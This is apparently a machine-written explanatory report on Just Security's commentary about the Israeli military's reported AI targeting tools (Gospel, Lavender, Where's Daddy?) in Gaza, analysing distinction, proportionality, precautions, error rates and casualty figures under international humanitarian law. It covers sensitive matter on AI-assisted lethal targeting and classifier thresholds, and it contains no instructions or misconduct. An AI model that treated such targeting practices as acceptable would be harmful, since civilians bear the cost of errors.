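# Just Security's Legal Commentary on AI-Assisted Targeting in Gaza, 2023 to 2024

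## The reported systems, the legal rules and Just Security's response

Just Security is an online forum for analysis of national security, foreign policy and rights. Its authors include former officials, academics, civil society workers and people directly affected by national security policies. Between October 2023 and September 2024 it published a few pieces that bear on the Israeli military's use of artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose targets in the Gaza Strip. The war there followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240.

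Two news investigations, in November 2023 and April 2024, reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) was using three systems: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), Where's Daddy? and Lavender. The legal argument that followed centered on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs the conduct of the warring parties.

Lawyers classify the Gospel and Lavender as AI decision-support systems, which process data to inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes. These systems do not fire weapons themselves. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) explains that a decision-support system shapes how information reaches its user, while the software in an autonomous system controls the machine's physical parts.

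### What +972 Magazine and Local Call reported

The journalist Yuval Abraham wrote both investigations, which +972 Magazine published with its Hebrew-language sister outlet Local Call on 30 November 2023 and 3 April 2024.

For the first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and also used Palestinian testimony, data from Gaza and official Israeli statements. Most of the article concerned looser rules on what the air force could bomb, including high-rises and public buildings that the sources called "power targets" and the family homes of suspected militants. It cited the Gospel, an AI system, to explain how the army could find so many targets. According to the sources, the system processes far more data than human analysts could and recommends, in real time, sites to bomb, including private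 homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, live.

Some of the evidence on scale came from named officials. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, had told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army's AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 operation in Gaza, compared with 50 a year at times in the past. The IDF also said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war. That is about 430 a day, against about 136 a day in 2021 and at most 122 in 2014. These attack figures do not show how many of the targets came from the Gospel.

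The April investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. The article identifies them only by letters, if at all. They described a system that lists people as targets, whereas the Gospel lists buildings.

By their account, the military feeds Lavender data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and the software learns which characteristics, or "features", they share. It then searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same features and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Someone has to decide how high a rating makes a person a potential target. B., a senior officer, said that this threshold changed, and that the army attacked at a lower one on days when it was short of targets.

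The article's best-known number depends on that choice. Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. B. described 37,000 as the peak of a total that "changed all the time" with the definition of a Hamas operative. The figure is a count of people whom the software marked at some point, not of people whom the IDF attacked or killed.

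A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. Software trained on such examples will tend to give high ratings to other civilians with similar communication patterns.

There is less evidence about which features Lavender used. The article's examples, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published under a pen name. The book is a general guide to building a "target machine" and does not name Lavender, so its examples illustrate the method but are weak evidence of Lavender's actual criteria.

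Where's Daddy? was one of the tracking programs used to find people once they had been marked. The officers said that Israeli surveillance could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house. Personnel entered names into the programs, which followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The first several thousand entries included members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said the lists later included everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names without orders from above.

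The officers also described reviews that took about 20 seconds, a known error rate of about 10 percent, and fixed limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Those claims drew most of the legal criticism.

Their accounts differ somewhat on timing. According to the article, the army approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a random sample of several hundred names. But E., another of the officers, said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. A third source said the tracking lists were expanded in the weeks when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. They agree that the practice took place early in the war, and the sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes.

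### The Israeli military's account

The IDF had publicised the Gospel before +972 did. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes a brief IDF post of 2 November 2023 about the military's Directorate of Targets, which said that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". DefenseMirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* quotes the IDF at greater length, including its statements that the system uses AI to produce a recommendation for a human researcher and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the researcher's own identification completely. A match is reassuring only if the researcher makes that identification independently.

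The IDF denied the claims about Lavender in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The IDF said that it uses no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and denied that the database was a list of people it could attack. It also rejected the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

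The IDF (2024) gave a fuller explanation on 18 June 2024, on a web page that it last updated on 19 October 2026. The page describes a sequence of human decisions. The Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects that an analyst might investigate. The analyst reviews the basis for the suggestion and any other relevant information, and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. An operational commander decides whether to strike, and IDF procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each attack. The IDF says that Lavender organises existing intelligence and that its output can never be the sole basis for treating someone as a target.

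The emphasis had shifted since the previous November, when the earlier post advertised a system that produced targets quickly with the help of AI. On the later page, the IDF describes tools that direct an analyst's attention and cannot "select or generate targets on their own".

Neither the IDF nor the officers dispute that the Gospel and Lavender exist, that the Gospel suggests structures for possible attack, or that Lavender brings together intelligence about members of armed groups. Both also say that a human makes a decision between the software's output and a strike. The officers complained that this decision had become a formality. Both accounts could be accurate on that point, since the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require and the officers described what they did under pressure for more targets.

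+972 and the IDF contradict each other on whether Lavender rates people. The claim that it does rests mainly on anonymous testimony, though +972 also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The colonel described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses any such system. But he was describing a tool that the military first used in May 2021, whereas +972's sources said the military had developed Lavender to create human targets in the current war. The lecture is therefore good evidence that the IDF had built software of this kind, but weaker evidence about Lavender itself.

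The figure of 37,000 and the account of Where's Daddy? come from the anonymous officers. Neither the April statement nor the June explanation names the tracking tool. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had also shared the accounts with the Guardian, so both outlets' material came from the same six people.

### The rules of international humanitarian law

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its rules matter most here.

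Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 50(1) defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces or certain similar groups. It adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, a presumption that is relevant to software that outputs a probability.

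Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) covers an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker expected beforehand. It sets no numerical ratio, and a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach.

Article 57, the most practical of the three rules, requires precautions in attack. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances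 at the time, including military circumstances.

Israel has never joined the Protocol, but the core rules bind it as customary international law, which forms when states generally and consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included all three rules in its 2005 study of customary IHL and found that they apply both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, so the classification of the conflict with Hamas makes little difference here. Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The IDF says that its targeting process includes assessments of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions.

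The presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) is less settled. Until it revised its law of war manual in 2023, for instance, the US Defense Department maintained that customary law contained no such presumption.

The Protocol does not forbid militaries from using AI to look for targets. The duties fall on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever software they use, so the legal dispute over Gaza is largely about what those people knew and checked.

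### Just Security's coverage

Just Security was publishing on the law of the war and on AI governance before either investigation appeared. A digest from October 2023 lists its expert guidance on the law of armed conflict in the Israel-Hamas war, by Ryan Goodman, Michael W. Meier and Tess Bridgeman, and the opening articles of a symposium on AI governance, which Brianna Rosen introduced. Rosen is a senior fellow at Just Security and, according to Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, a strategy and policy fellow at the University of Oxford.

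Rosen brought the two subjects together in *Unhuman Killings*, which Just Security published in the week of 9 to 15 December 2023, about two weeks after +972's first investigation. The article's central claim is that AI had sped up and widened Israeli targeting so much that verification suffered. Rosen presented much of this as likely, acknowledged that the public could not evaluate classified programs, and closed with twelve questions for officials on topics such as error rates and the time personnel spend checking each target. Rosen also pointed to a gap in regulation. The UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in October 2023, but such a treaty would probably not cover the Gospel, which is neither fully autonomous nor a weapon. The article appeared almost four months before the Lavender investigation, so it was not a response to the claims about ratings, Where's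 Daddy? or 20-second reviews.

Just Security's listings for spring 2024 include no article devoted to Lavender. The AI item in its digest for 7 to 13 April is about a US House meeting on White House AI policy, and the one in its digest for 21 to 27 April is about oversight of AI in US national security. By then, legal commentary on the Israeli systems was appearing elsewhere. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* cites an article by Gal Dahan and Tal Mimran published on 20 April 2024 in Opinio Juris, an international law blog.

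The next relevant piece on Just Security was *The Machine Got it Wrong?* by Arthur Holland Michel, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. The Council lists the article under 13 May 2024. Holland Michel presented a new report for the ICRC on AI in military decisions and argued that people who act on a system's output must understand the uncertainties, assumptions and biases built into it. The article uses Gaza as an example without naming Lavender, and cites "recent reporting" that regularly changing phone numbers can help to mark someone there as a combatant. +972's Lavender article includes a very similar example, taken from the Unit 8200 commander's book.

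The last item is a podcast episode of 12 September 2024, *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit*, in which Rosen discussed an international summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. More than two thousand experts had attended the summit. In its introduction to the episode, Just Security calls Gaza and Ukraine "battle labs" for the technology, but the stated subject is the summit and what it could contribute to international rules.

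## Distinction: can targets be verified when they are produced this fast?

Rosen argues in Just Security that AI weakened the IDF's checks on targets. AI lets the military find far more targets than before, and it makes junior operatives worth pursuing, when killing them once brought too little military benefit to justify the effort of finding them. The capacity to review targets does not grow to match, so each target gets less scrutiny and the attacker mistakes more civilians for combatants.

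Public figures support the claim about numbers, but Rosen inferred most of the rest of the argument. Later evidence bears on each part, sometimes in ways Rosen did not anticipate.

### The target-production figures

Rosen's most striking figures come from Kochavi, who compared 50 targets a year with 100 a day in 2021. The comparison sets what were probably quiet periods against an eleven-day war. Kochavi also said the military attacked half of the new targets. If the system ran for all eleven days, it supplied about 1,100 targets, and the military attacked about 550 of them. Israel attacked 1,500 targets in that operation, so most must have come from existing lists or other methods.

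Rosen cited an IDF statement that its "target factory" had completed more than 12,000 targets, or about 440 a day, in the first 27 days of the war that began in October 2023. Rosen also wrote that Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza. That comparison is correct for the 2014 war, in which Israel struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets, the most in any of those earlier wars.

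The daily rate rose less steeply. By +972 Magazine's figures, Israel attacked about 155 targets a day in the war that began in December 2008 and nearly 190 a day in 2012, years before the IDF set up its AI-based target centre in 2019. The 25,000 comes to around 380 a day, about twice the 2012 rate. The bigger change was that Israel could keep bombing at that pace. Intelligence sources told the magazine that, at 100 to 200 attacks a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. This fits Rosen's point that Israel used to run out of targets and no longer did.

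The figures also don't show how long anyone spent checking each target. A senior officer had told the Jerusalem Post earlier in 2023 that the military could now generate targets faster than it attacked them. It may therefore have entered the war with a stock of files that analysts had had months to examine. But a summer report on who used a building is weak evidence of who was inside it in October.

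### Junior operatives and the time for review

The Lavender investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, supports the claim about junior operatives, but in the officers' account the army decided to target them before it turned to AI. After 7 October, they said, army commanders decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever their rank. The older process required an officer to cross-check the evidence on each person, which was possible for a few dozen Hamas commanders but not for tens of thousands of names, so the army used AI to make the policy practicable.

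Targeting junior fighters does not in itself breach the rule of distinction, because a party may attack members of an organised armed group regardless of rank. (Their low military value matters for proportionality.) The difficulty is identifying them. B., the senior officer, said the army did not know who the junior operatives were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. The wider policy therefore extended to the people about whom Israel had the least intelligence, which is a better reason to expect mistakes than the size of the list.

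Rosen gave no staffing figures to support the claim that review could not keep up. Rosen relied on a remark to the US broadcaster NPR that acceleration leaves reviews "more and more constrained", and attributed it to Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting. *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, published in April 2024 by the international lawyers Bo and Dorsey, attributes the same words to Suchman, an academic critic of military AI. The attribution matters because the remark would carry more weight from someone who had taken part in targeting, and because Mimran has since defended the IDF's process.

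The war crimes researcher Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tried to estimate the lawyers' workload. The IDF announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran had put the number of available lawyers at no more than about 50, and Elliott guessed that ten of them were on duty for targeting at any one time. Each would have had about 17 minutes per target. However, the IDF's spokesperson gave a lower count on 11 October, 2,687 targets in five days, which would allow about 27 minutes.

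Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, and that trained commanders routinely judge legality for themselves. Elliott answered that Israel relies on legal review when it defends its air strikes. Cox is right about the legal requirement, and analysts do most of the verification in any case. Kochavi said that the IDF's target centre had hundreds of staff. If 100 analysts had been on duty at once (an invented figure), each would have had nearly three hours per target at a rate of 36 targets an hour, so the rate of strikes does not show whether the checks were adequate.

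One member of the target centre told +972 Magazine that staff followed a checklist and had "no time to delve deep into the target". B. spent 20 seconds reviewing each person Lavender had marked, checked only that the target was male, and did dozens of these reviews a day. But even 100 such reviews take only 33 minutes, so lack of time hardly explains why they were so short. Another officer defended the practice by saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower. On this evidence, the cursory review was at least partly a decision about where to direct effort, which more staff or slower software would not necessarily have changed.

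Rosen's conclusion also combines the claim that more targets produce more mistakes with the claim that each target became more likely to be a mistake. The number of mistakes will rise with the number of targets even if the error rate stays the same. At a hypothetical rate of 5 percent, 1,500 targets yield 75 mistakes and 25,000 yield 1,250. Showing that the error rate rose requires a comparison with the older method, and neither Rosen nor the later critics give an error rate for it.

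### The missing records of rejected targets

Rosen made a separate argument about data, drawing on a 2021 report by JINSA, a US think tank that works on security ties with Israel. The report said that the IDF had trained its algorithms on billions of pieces of intelligence about Hamas and Islamic Jihad, but had no comparable material on what to reject because it had not kept records of the possible targets that analysts examined and decided against.

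Software that sorts cases into groups normally learns from examples of each. Rejected targets would have been especially useful examples because they are people or buildings that looked suspicious until an analyst examined them more closely. Without them, a system can learn what militants have in common but has little information to distinguish a militant from, say, a police officer who phones the same people.

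Training is still possible despite the gap. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre and found that the tool described in it used "positive unlabeled learning". This method suits data with no confirmed negatives, because it learns from a set of confirmed cases and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has established. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or used the same underlying technology, and says that the process depends largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

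The method can work well when the confirmed cases are typical of the whole group, but in Gaza they may not have been. If Israel had not tracked junior operatives, its confirmed examples probably overrepresented commanders and other well-known members, whose habits may differ from those of the rank and file. The lack of negatives also makes errors hard to measure, because someone has to check a sample of the results by hand. But Rosen described the missing records as a past limitation, and the IDF could have started keeping them after 2021.

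Other parts of Rosen's case on accuracy are weaker. Rosen warns that AI systems may "hallucinate", or make up information. That fault is known mainly from generative models, which compose text or images, and neither the IDF nor the intelligence sources describe the Gospel or Lavender as generative. A system that scores people is more likely to err by giving a civilian a high score. Rosen also notes that facial recognition is less accurate for people of colour, especially darker-skinned women. How much this matters depends on how much the targeting systems relied on facial recognition. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, suggests that the IDF may have used it as an input, but acknowledges that Lavender's exact data are unknown.

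Rosen's concern about outdated and misread information is more convincing. In Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, an interview after the Lavender investigation, Rosen pointed out that frequent moves from house to house are a poor sign of militancy when everyone is moving. By late November 2023, the war had displaced about 1.7 million people within Gaza. If Lavender used changes of address as a feature, as the Unit 8200 commander's book suggests such a system might, that feature would have lost most of its value within weeks.

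### What the 10 percent error figure means

The 10 percent figure came from a random sample of several hundred names that the army checked before it approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists. The checkers concluded that the system had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. Ynetnews also reports the sampling, but its account seems to draw on the same officers' testimony, so it adds little independent support.

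If 10 percent of the 37,000 marked people were marked in error, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people. The sources give no figure for how many of them the IDF attacked. The error rate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. Assuming a sample of 300 people, the result would be consistent with about 2,400 to 5,000 wrongly marked people.

The definition of an operative could matter much more. The checkers tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, police and civil defence. Under IHL, such civil servants are generally civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Suppose 3,700 of the people the checkers would have accepted as correct were civil defence workers or police officers with no military role. The reported accuracy would still be 90 percent, but the list would contain 7,400 civilians. Rosen made the same point in a Responsible Statecraft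 interview, according to which the margin of error could be "much greater" depending on how Israel classified people.

Bo and Dorsey take the figure to mean it is known in advance that one in ten of the "individuals or objects" the systems select will not be a lawful target. But the officers gave the figure only for Lavender, so it doesn't measure errors among the buildings that the Gospel recommends. It also describes Lavender's list before any later review. A good review would remove some of the errors, but checking that a target is male would not remove any of the civilian men on the list.

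"Accuracy" can also mean the share of an entire population that a system classifies correctly, and a system can score well on that measure even if many of the people on its target list are civilians. In an invented example, a population of 1,000,000 people includes 30,000 operatives. A classifier catches 95 percent of the operatives, or 28,500, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 970,000 people, or 9,700. It classifies almost 99 percent of the population correctly, but about 25 percent of the 38,200 people it flags are civilians. Civilians outnumber operatives so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

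The threshold for marking someone changes the result. The table keeps the same invented population and adds a stricter and a looser setting.

| Setting (all figures invented) | Operatives marked | Operatives missed | Civilians marked | Civilian share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 21,000 | 9,000 | 970 | 4% |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 28,500 | 1,500 | 9,700 | 25% |
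| Loose: catches 98%, wrongly flags 3% | 29,400 | 600 | 29,100 | 50% |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 900 operatives and 19,400 civilians. The people a lower threshold adds are much more likely to be civilians than those already on the list. The army reportedly made a habit of lowering the threshold, and an error rate that checkers measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. If the sample came from a stricter setting than the one that produced the peak of 37,000, the estimate of 3,700 is probably too low.

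### What the duty to verify requires

In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, offered the fullest legal defence of the systems. Schmitt quoted Rosen's conclusion about tempo and misidentification as one of the criticisms in circulation, without naming Rosen, but found "nothing inherently unlawful" about either tool. A modern military collects more information than people can sort, and it makes targeting errors when it overlooks or misroutes a report. Software that gathers everything known about a building or a person can therefore help with verification, and may free time for a closer look. Schmitt even finds it arguable that failing to use such tools could, in some circumstances, breach the duty to take precautions.

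Schmitt replied that the 20-second check was one step in a longer process and that the time needed depends on the target. An analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly but needs to do far more to establish the status of a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the time. This reasoning does not support so short a check for the strikes the officers described, in which the army bombed suspected junior militants in their homes.

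Schmitt acknowledged analysing the systems in the abstract, without first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used them. The analysis also largely accepts the IDF's description of Lavender as a database that does not identify targets, which is the point in dispute. Schmitt called reports that some analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling". If those reports are accurate, Schmitt and Rosen disagree more about the facts than about the law.

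Elliott, a much sharper critic of the IDF, also accepts that the tools could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then investigated each of the 37,000 people and each recommended building. Elliott suspects that the IDF designed the tools to aid analysis in this way but, under the pressure of the first weeks, came to use them to validate targets. Cox thinks this hypothesis rests on conjecture and anonymous sources, and that the IDF might equally have used the technology to comply with the law and reduce harm. The legal value of a first filter depends on the review that follows, and the two sides give incompatible accounts of that review.

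Most of this debate concerns the person who reviews the output. Renato Wolf's 2025 article, *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, looks at what happens earlier. Wolf uses the reported account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that it is true, and argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians:

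- **Legal qualification.** Commanders and lawyers decide which class of people they may attack, such as members of Hamas's military wing. A class that includes civil defence workers is wrong from the start, however well the software performs.
- **Method.** The military chooses between human analysts alone and analysts with AI support. Wolf sees no inherent reason why the AI-supported method must make more mistakes.
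- **Features.** The system can rarely observe what makes someone a lawful target, so it relies on proxies, such as shared chat groups. Each may be weak, but several together can be a stronger indication.
- **Classification.** The software marks people and an operator confirms or rejects them. The operator is useful only to the extent that they catch the software's mistakes.
- **Identification and location.** The military has to establish that the person at a given place is the one it marked.

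Wolf says that a military should first find out how often its chosen combination of features wrongly marks civilians. Without that rate, commanders cannot judge whether the method distinguishes well enough to be lawful, or what a further precaution would achieve. If the rate is extremely high and operators do not correct the errors, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack. By the officers' account, the IDF did consider this question when it checked a sample, but it took the result as a reason to stop checking individual cases, and then changed the threshold.

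The sample did not cover errors made at the last stage, when the military locates the target. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed at home. Such an error can occur even when the original name on the list is correct. If 90 percent of the people Lavender marked were operatives and the military then found the right person 90 percent of the time (the second figure is hypothetical), 81 percent of attacks would be aimed at an actual operative. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data alone too imprecise to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. People also made this kind of mistake before AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

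The word "feasible" allows a state to weigh the military disadvantages of a precaution. On Wolf's reading, a state must take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs those disadvantages. Halving an error rate of two in ten would spare many more people than halving a rate of one in 100, so the law can require more delay and more staff from a military with an inaccurate system. The same test applies to the choice of threshold.

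Bo and Dorsey argue that rapid decisions endanger this duty whether or not a military uses AI. They cite an intelligence source who said that the army sometimes saved time by shelling a wide area around a phone's approximate position, when a little more work would have located the target more precisely. That practice doesn't require AI, but AI adds to the pressure by supplying a constant flow of new targets, and people tend to act on a recommendation even when waiting would be wiser. Bo and Dorsey favour tactical patience, and Rosen similarly proposed that militaries use the time AI saves to review targets more carefully.

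The law requires attackers to spend more time verifying some targets than others. A rocket crew about to fire leaves little time for further checks. A suspected junior militant at home with his family usually poses a less immediate threat, so the military can more easily take another hour to confirm who he is.

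## Proportionality: does the civilian toll show unlawful attacks, and is AI the cause?

Even a strike on a correctly identified militant has to be proportionate. Rosen treats the death toll in Gaza as a sign that Israeli targeting had gone wrong, and suggests AI as part of the explanation. These claims are separate, because a military can carry out disproportionate attacks without any software, or use software to speed up a campaign in which every attack is lawful.

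### The casualty figures

In Just Security, Rosen mainly compares the civilian share of deaths in Israeli campaigns from 2012 to 2023, roughly 30 to 40 percent, with the share in the new war, more than 60 percent. The figures come from Yagil Levy, a sociologist at the Open University of Israel. The Irish Times' *Unprecedented killing* (2023) puts the civilian share at about 40 percent of those killed in air strikes in three campaigns between 2012 and 2022, 33 percent in an operation earlier in 2023, and 61 percent in the first three weeks of the new war. The 61 percent figure therefore covers only part of the two months Rosen was writing about.

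The IDF estimated that it had killed two civilians for every militant, a ratio a spokesperson called "tremendously positive". By that estimate, 67 percent of the dead were civilians. The share is higher under another Israeli estimate. In late November 2023, +972 Magazine reported that the army believed it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 militants. The authorities in Gaza had counted 14,800 dead by then, which would make the civilian share 80 to 93 percent, or somewhat less if the count missed militants buried in tunnels or under rubble.

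In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* drew on a classified Israeli record of militant deaths. The Forward cautioned that such data indicates a high civilian share but does not prove it. The record may not include every militant death.

Larry Lewis, a specialist in reducing civilian harm who has advised the US State Department, instead measured civilian deaths per attack in *Israeli Civilian Harm Mitigation in Gaza*, a March 2024 Just Security article that does not discuss AI. He started with about 29,200 reported deaths, subtracted the 12,000 fighters the IDF claimed to have killed and about 1,800 deaths that would have occurred anyway, and divided the rest by 29,000 air strikes. The result was at least 54 civilians killed per 100 attacks (the rounded inputs give 53). In Raqqa, which a US-led coalition took from Islamic State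 in 2017, the equivalent figure was 1.7 using the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths and 7 using the count by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

Using the IDF's figure for fighters makes the estimate cautious, since only about 9,700 of the dead were men. But the calculation counts deaths from shelling and ground fighting as deaths from air strikes, which raises the result.

An article in War on the Rocks rejects the comparison itself, arguing that Gaza was a high-intensity urban campaign unlike even the battles against Islamic State, and that treating them alike distorts judgments about proportionality. JINSA's *Battle for Legitimacy in Urban Warfare* similarly argues that large-scale combat requires a different approach to civilian risk than counterterrorism does. More intense fighting can explain a higher total of civilian deaths, but it is a weaker explanation for more deaths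 per attack, particularly when the army was also pursuing less important targets than before.

### What a total can show

None of these figures can show whether Israel broke the rule of proportionality, because the rule applies to each attack separately. Suppose ten attacks killed ten militants and 20 civilians, a ratio of two civilians to each militant. All ten may have been lawful if each killed one militant and two civilians. But if one attack killed all 20 civilians to reach a single low-ranking fighter, that attack was probably unlawful. A ratio of deaths also leaves out the military value of destroying a tunnel or a rocket store, and the injuries and property damage that count as civilian harm.

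In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF stressed that commanders assess proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on its results. That is the correct test, but it becomes a weaker defence as a war goes on. A commander who has seen similar strikes kill far more people than expected cannot reasonably keep relying on the same estimates. Lewis found no tangible evidence that the IDF was collecting and analysing data on civilian harm in order to adapt.

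Records of individual incidents are more useful than totals. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 25 days in October 2023. When civilians died alongside relatives, an average of at least 15 family members were killed, more than in any other conflict Airwars has documented. More than nine in ten of the women and children killed died in residential buildings. An investigator would have good reason to start with these cases, but would still need to know whom the IDF was targeting and how many people it expected to find there.

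### A junior operative at home

The Lavender article in the AI Incident Database describes attacks that are especially hard to justify. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked. B. said the limit began at 15, fell to five after a week, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", and then rose again. The army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

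Other reports support the range. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) relays a New York Times report that, immediately after 7 October, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. According to the NZ Herald, Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, puts the limit at about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member. In the same article, Mimran says the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. These accounts may share some sources, but the reported limit has wider support than the count of 37,000.

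Such a limit may determine who must approve a strike without settling whether the strike is lawful. Under the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" used by US forces, an officer needed a superior's approval for a strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. A strike below the cut-off still had to be proportionate. The rule Reuters describes could have worked the same way. But +972's sources described a fixed allowance for every suspected junior militant, with nobody weighing the individual case. If that is accurate, commanders skipped an assessment the law requires, even if some of the strikes would have passed it.

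The IDF denies this. It says that it assesses each strike individually and that its procedures do not permit strikes "on a category basis".

If commanders did make the proportionality assessment, they would have had to weigh up to 20 expected civilian deaths, mostly of women and children by one officer's account, against the advantage of killing one fighter whom another officer considered of very low importance. The expected advantage is even smaller if the man might not be a fighter or might not be at home. A particular junior operative could matter more than his rank suggests, but routinely accepting 20 civilian deaths to kill one such man is very hard to defend.

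One possible defence is to measure the military advantage more broadly. In *Israel's Rewriting of the Law of War* (Just Security, December 2023), Leonard Rubenstein collected Israeli statements that do this. A government spokesperson described the expected advantage as the destruction of Hamas. Pnina Sharvit Baruch, a former head of the military's international law department, wrote that many civilian deaths would not necessarily be excessive given the threat from Hamas. Rubenstein objected that no attack could be disproportionate if commanders weighed its harm against the benefit of winning the war.

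In the revised text, Baruch says instead that destroying each segment of Hamas's infrastructure offers a significant advantage. This is closer to the accepted test, although Rubenstein saw no substantive change. Some states, including the United Kingdom, count the advantage from an attack "as a whole" rather than from each part of it, so a commander may consider how one strike helps a wider attack. This is still much narrower than counting the aim of the entire war.

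Rosen told Responsible Statecraft in April 2024 that Israel's interpretation of principles such as proportionality was "in some ways, much more permissive" than that of other states. Rosen gave no example in the interview, but the statements Rubenstein collected fit the description.

The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save expensive guided ones. One of them, C., called the targets "unimportant people". If the army considered a man too unimportant for a guided bomb, killing him is unlikely to justify 20 civilian deaths. The officers also said the army attacked these men at home because they were easier to find there, and that no military activity took place in the houses. The army might have spared their families by waiting for the men to leave or by using smaller weapons.

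The IDF replied that unguided bombs are standard weapons, that its aircraft calculate the release point to make them precise, and that the clear majority of its munitions are guided. Rosen cites a US intelligence estimate that nearly half were unguided, which is roughly compatible with the IDF's last claim. But even a precise bomb can kill a family if it destroys the house they are in. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia of the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar point about guided 2,000-pound bombs, which can hit the intended spot and still kill people far from it.

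### Policy and software

In the December article, Rosen lists four causes of the death toll besides AI: Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians, looser Israeli targeting rules, bombs with larger blast radii and the high share of unguided munitions. Hamas's tactics help explain why any war in Gaza kills civilians, but they explain the increase over earlier campaigns less well, because Hamas operated from populated areas then too. The other three causes are Israeli decisions about rules and weapons.

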